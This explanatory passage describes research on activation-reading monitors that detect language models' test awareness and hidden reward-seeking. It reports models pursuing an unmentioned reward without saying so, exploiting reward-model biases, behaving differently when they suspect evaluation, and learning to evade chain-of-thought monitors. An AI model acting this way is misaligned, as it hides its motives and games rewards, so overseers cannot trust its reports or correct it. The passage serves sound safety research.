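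These percentages don't show how strongly a model suspects a test. If each of the 50 descriptions of a response had a 1 in 1,000 chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5% of responses (1 − 0.999^50) would count as test-aware. The measure can also be too low. Across the whole blackmail evaluation, it showed less awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the 50 points covered so little of each response. Comparisons are more informative, and making prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate.

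The team then asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When they added a line to its system prompt that assigned a reward to even numbers, it nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. To alter the model's belief about the reward, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the tool's description of the activation at the end of the reward text. They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations at that one point.

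The model became much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for. Random changes had less effect, and every answer was still a number, so the intervention hadn't simply disrupted the model. Its even answers had depended at least partly on what it believed about the reward. Anthropic reported a similar result from training Claude Fable 5, where suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

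Weakening models' belief that they are being tested has given less consistent results. The self-preservation study weakened it in two models, not including Haiku 4.5, and neither became more self-preserving, which suggests that they hadn't been acting less self-preserving because they thought they were being tested. When OpenAI tried it on the late o3 checkpoint and the released o3, behaviour improved on some tests and got worse on others. In some cases, misbehaviour disappeared whether the researchers weakened the belief or strengthened it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya take this as a sign that the distinction these models make isn't quite between tests and real use.

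A lack of change may also mean that the intervention was too weak. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that produces a particular marker when it appears to be in an evaluation. A sentence in the system prompt saying that this was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker. Adding patterns to the model's activations reduced it less.

The descriptions of activations can also be wrong. They often include made-up details about the text the model is reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to general themes and to claims that recur at several points. The results also depend on where in the model the tool reads. One version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. When the tool read near the middle of this model, its descriptions mentioned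 reward models and their biases, but two-thirds of the way through they mentioned individual biases without any reference to reward models.

Anthropic nevertheless used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), the company's interpretability team is concerned that reading models' outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning in the chain of thought. The team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly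 understood.

A developer could train a model until such a monitor no longer detected any reasoning about the grader, but the model might only learn to evade the monitor, as models have done when their reward depended on a clean chain of thought. OpenAI is instead testing new detectors on the metagaming that models still write out, which it can do only as long as models keep writing it out.
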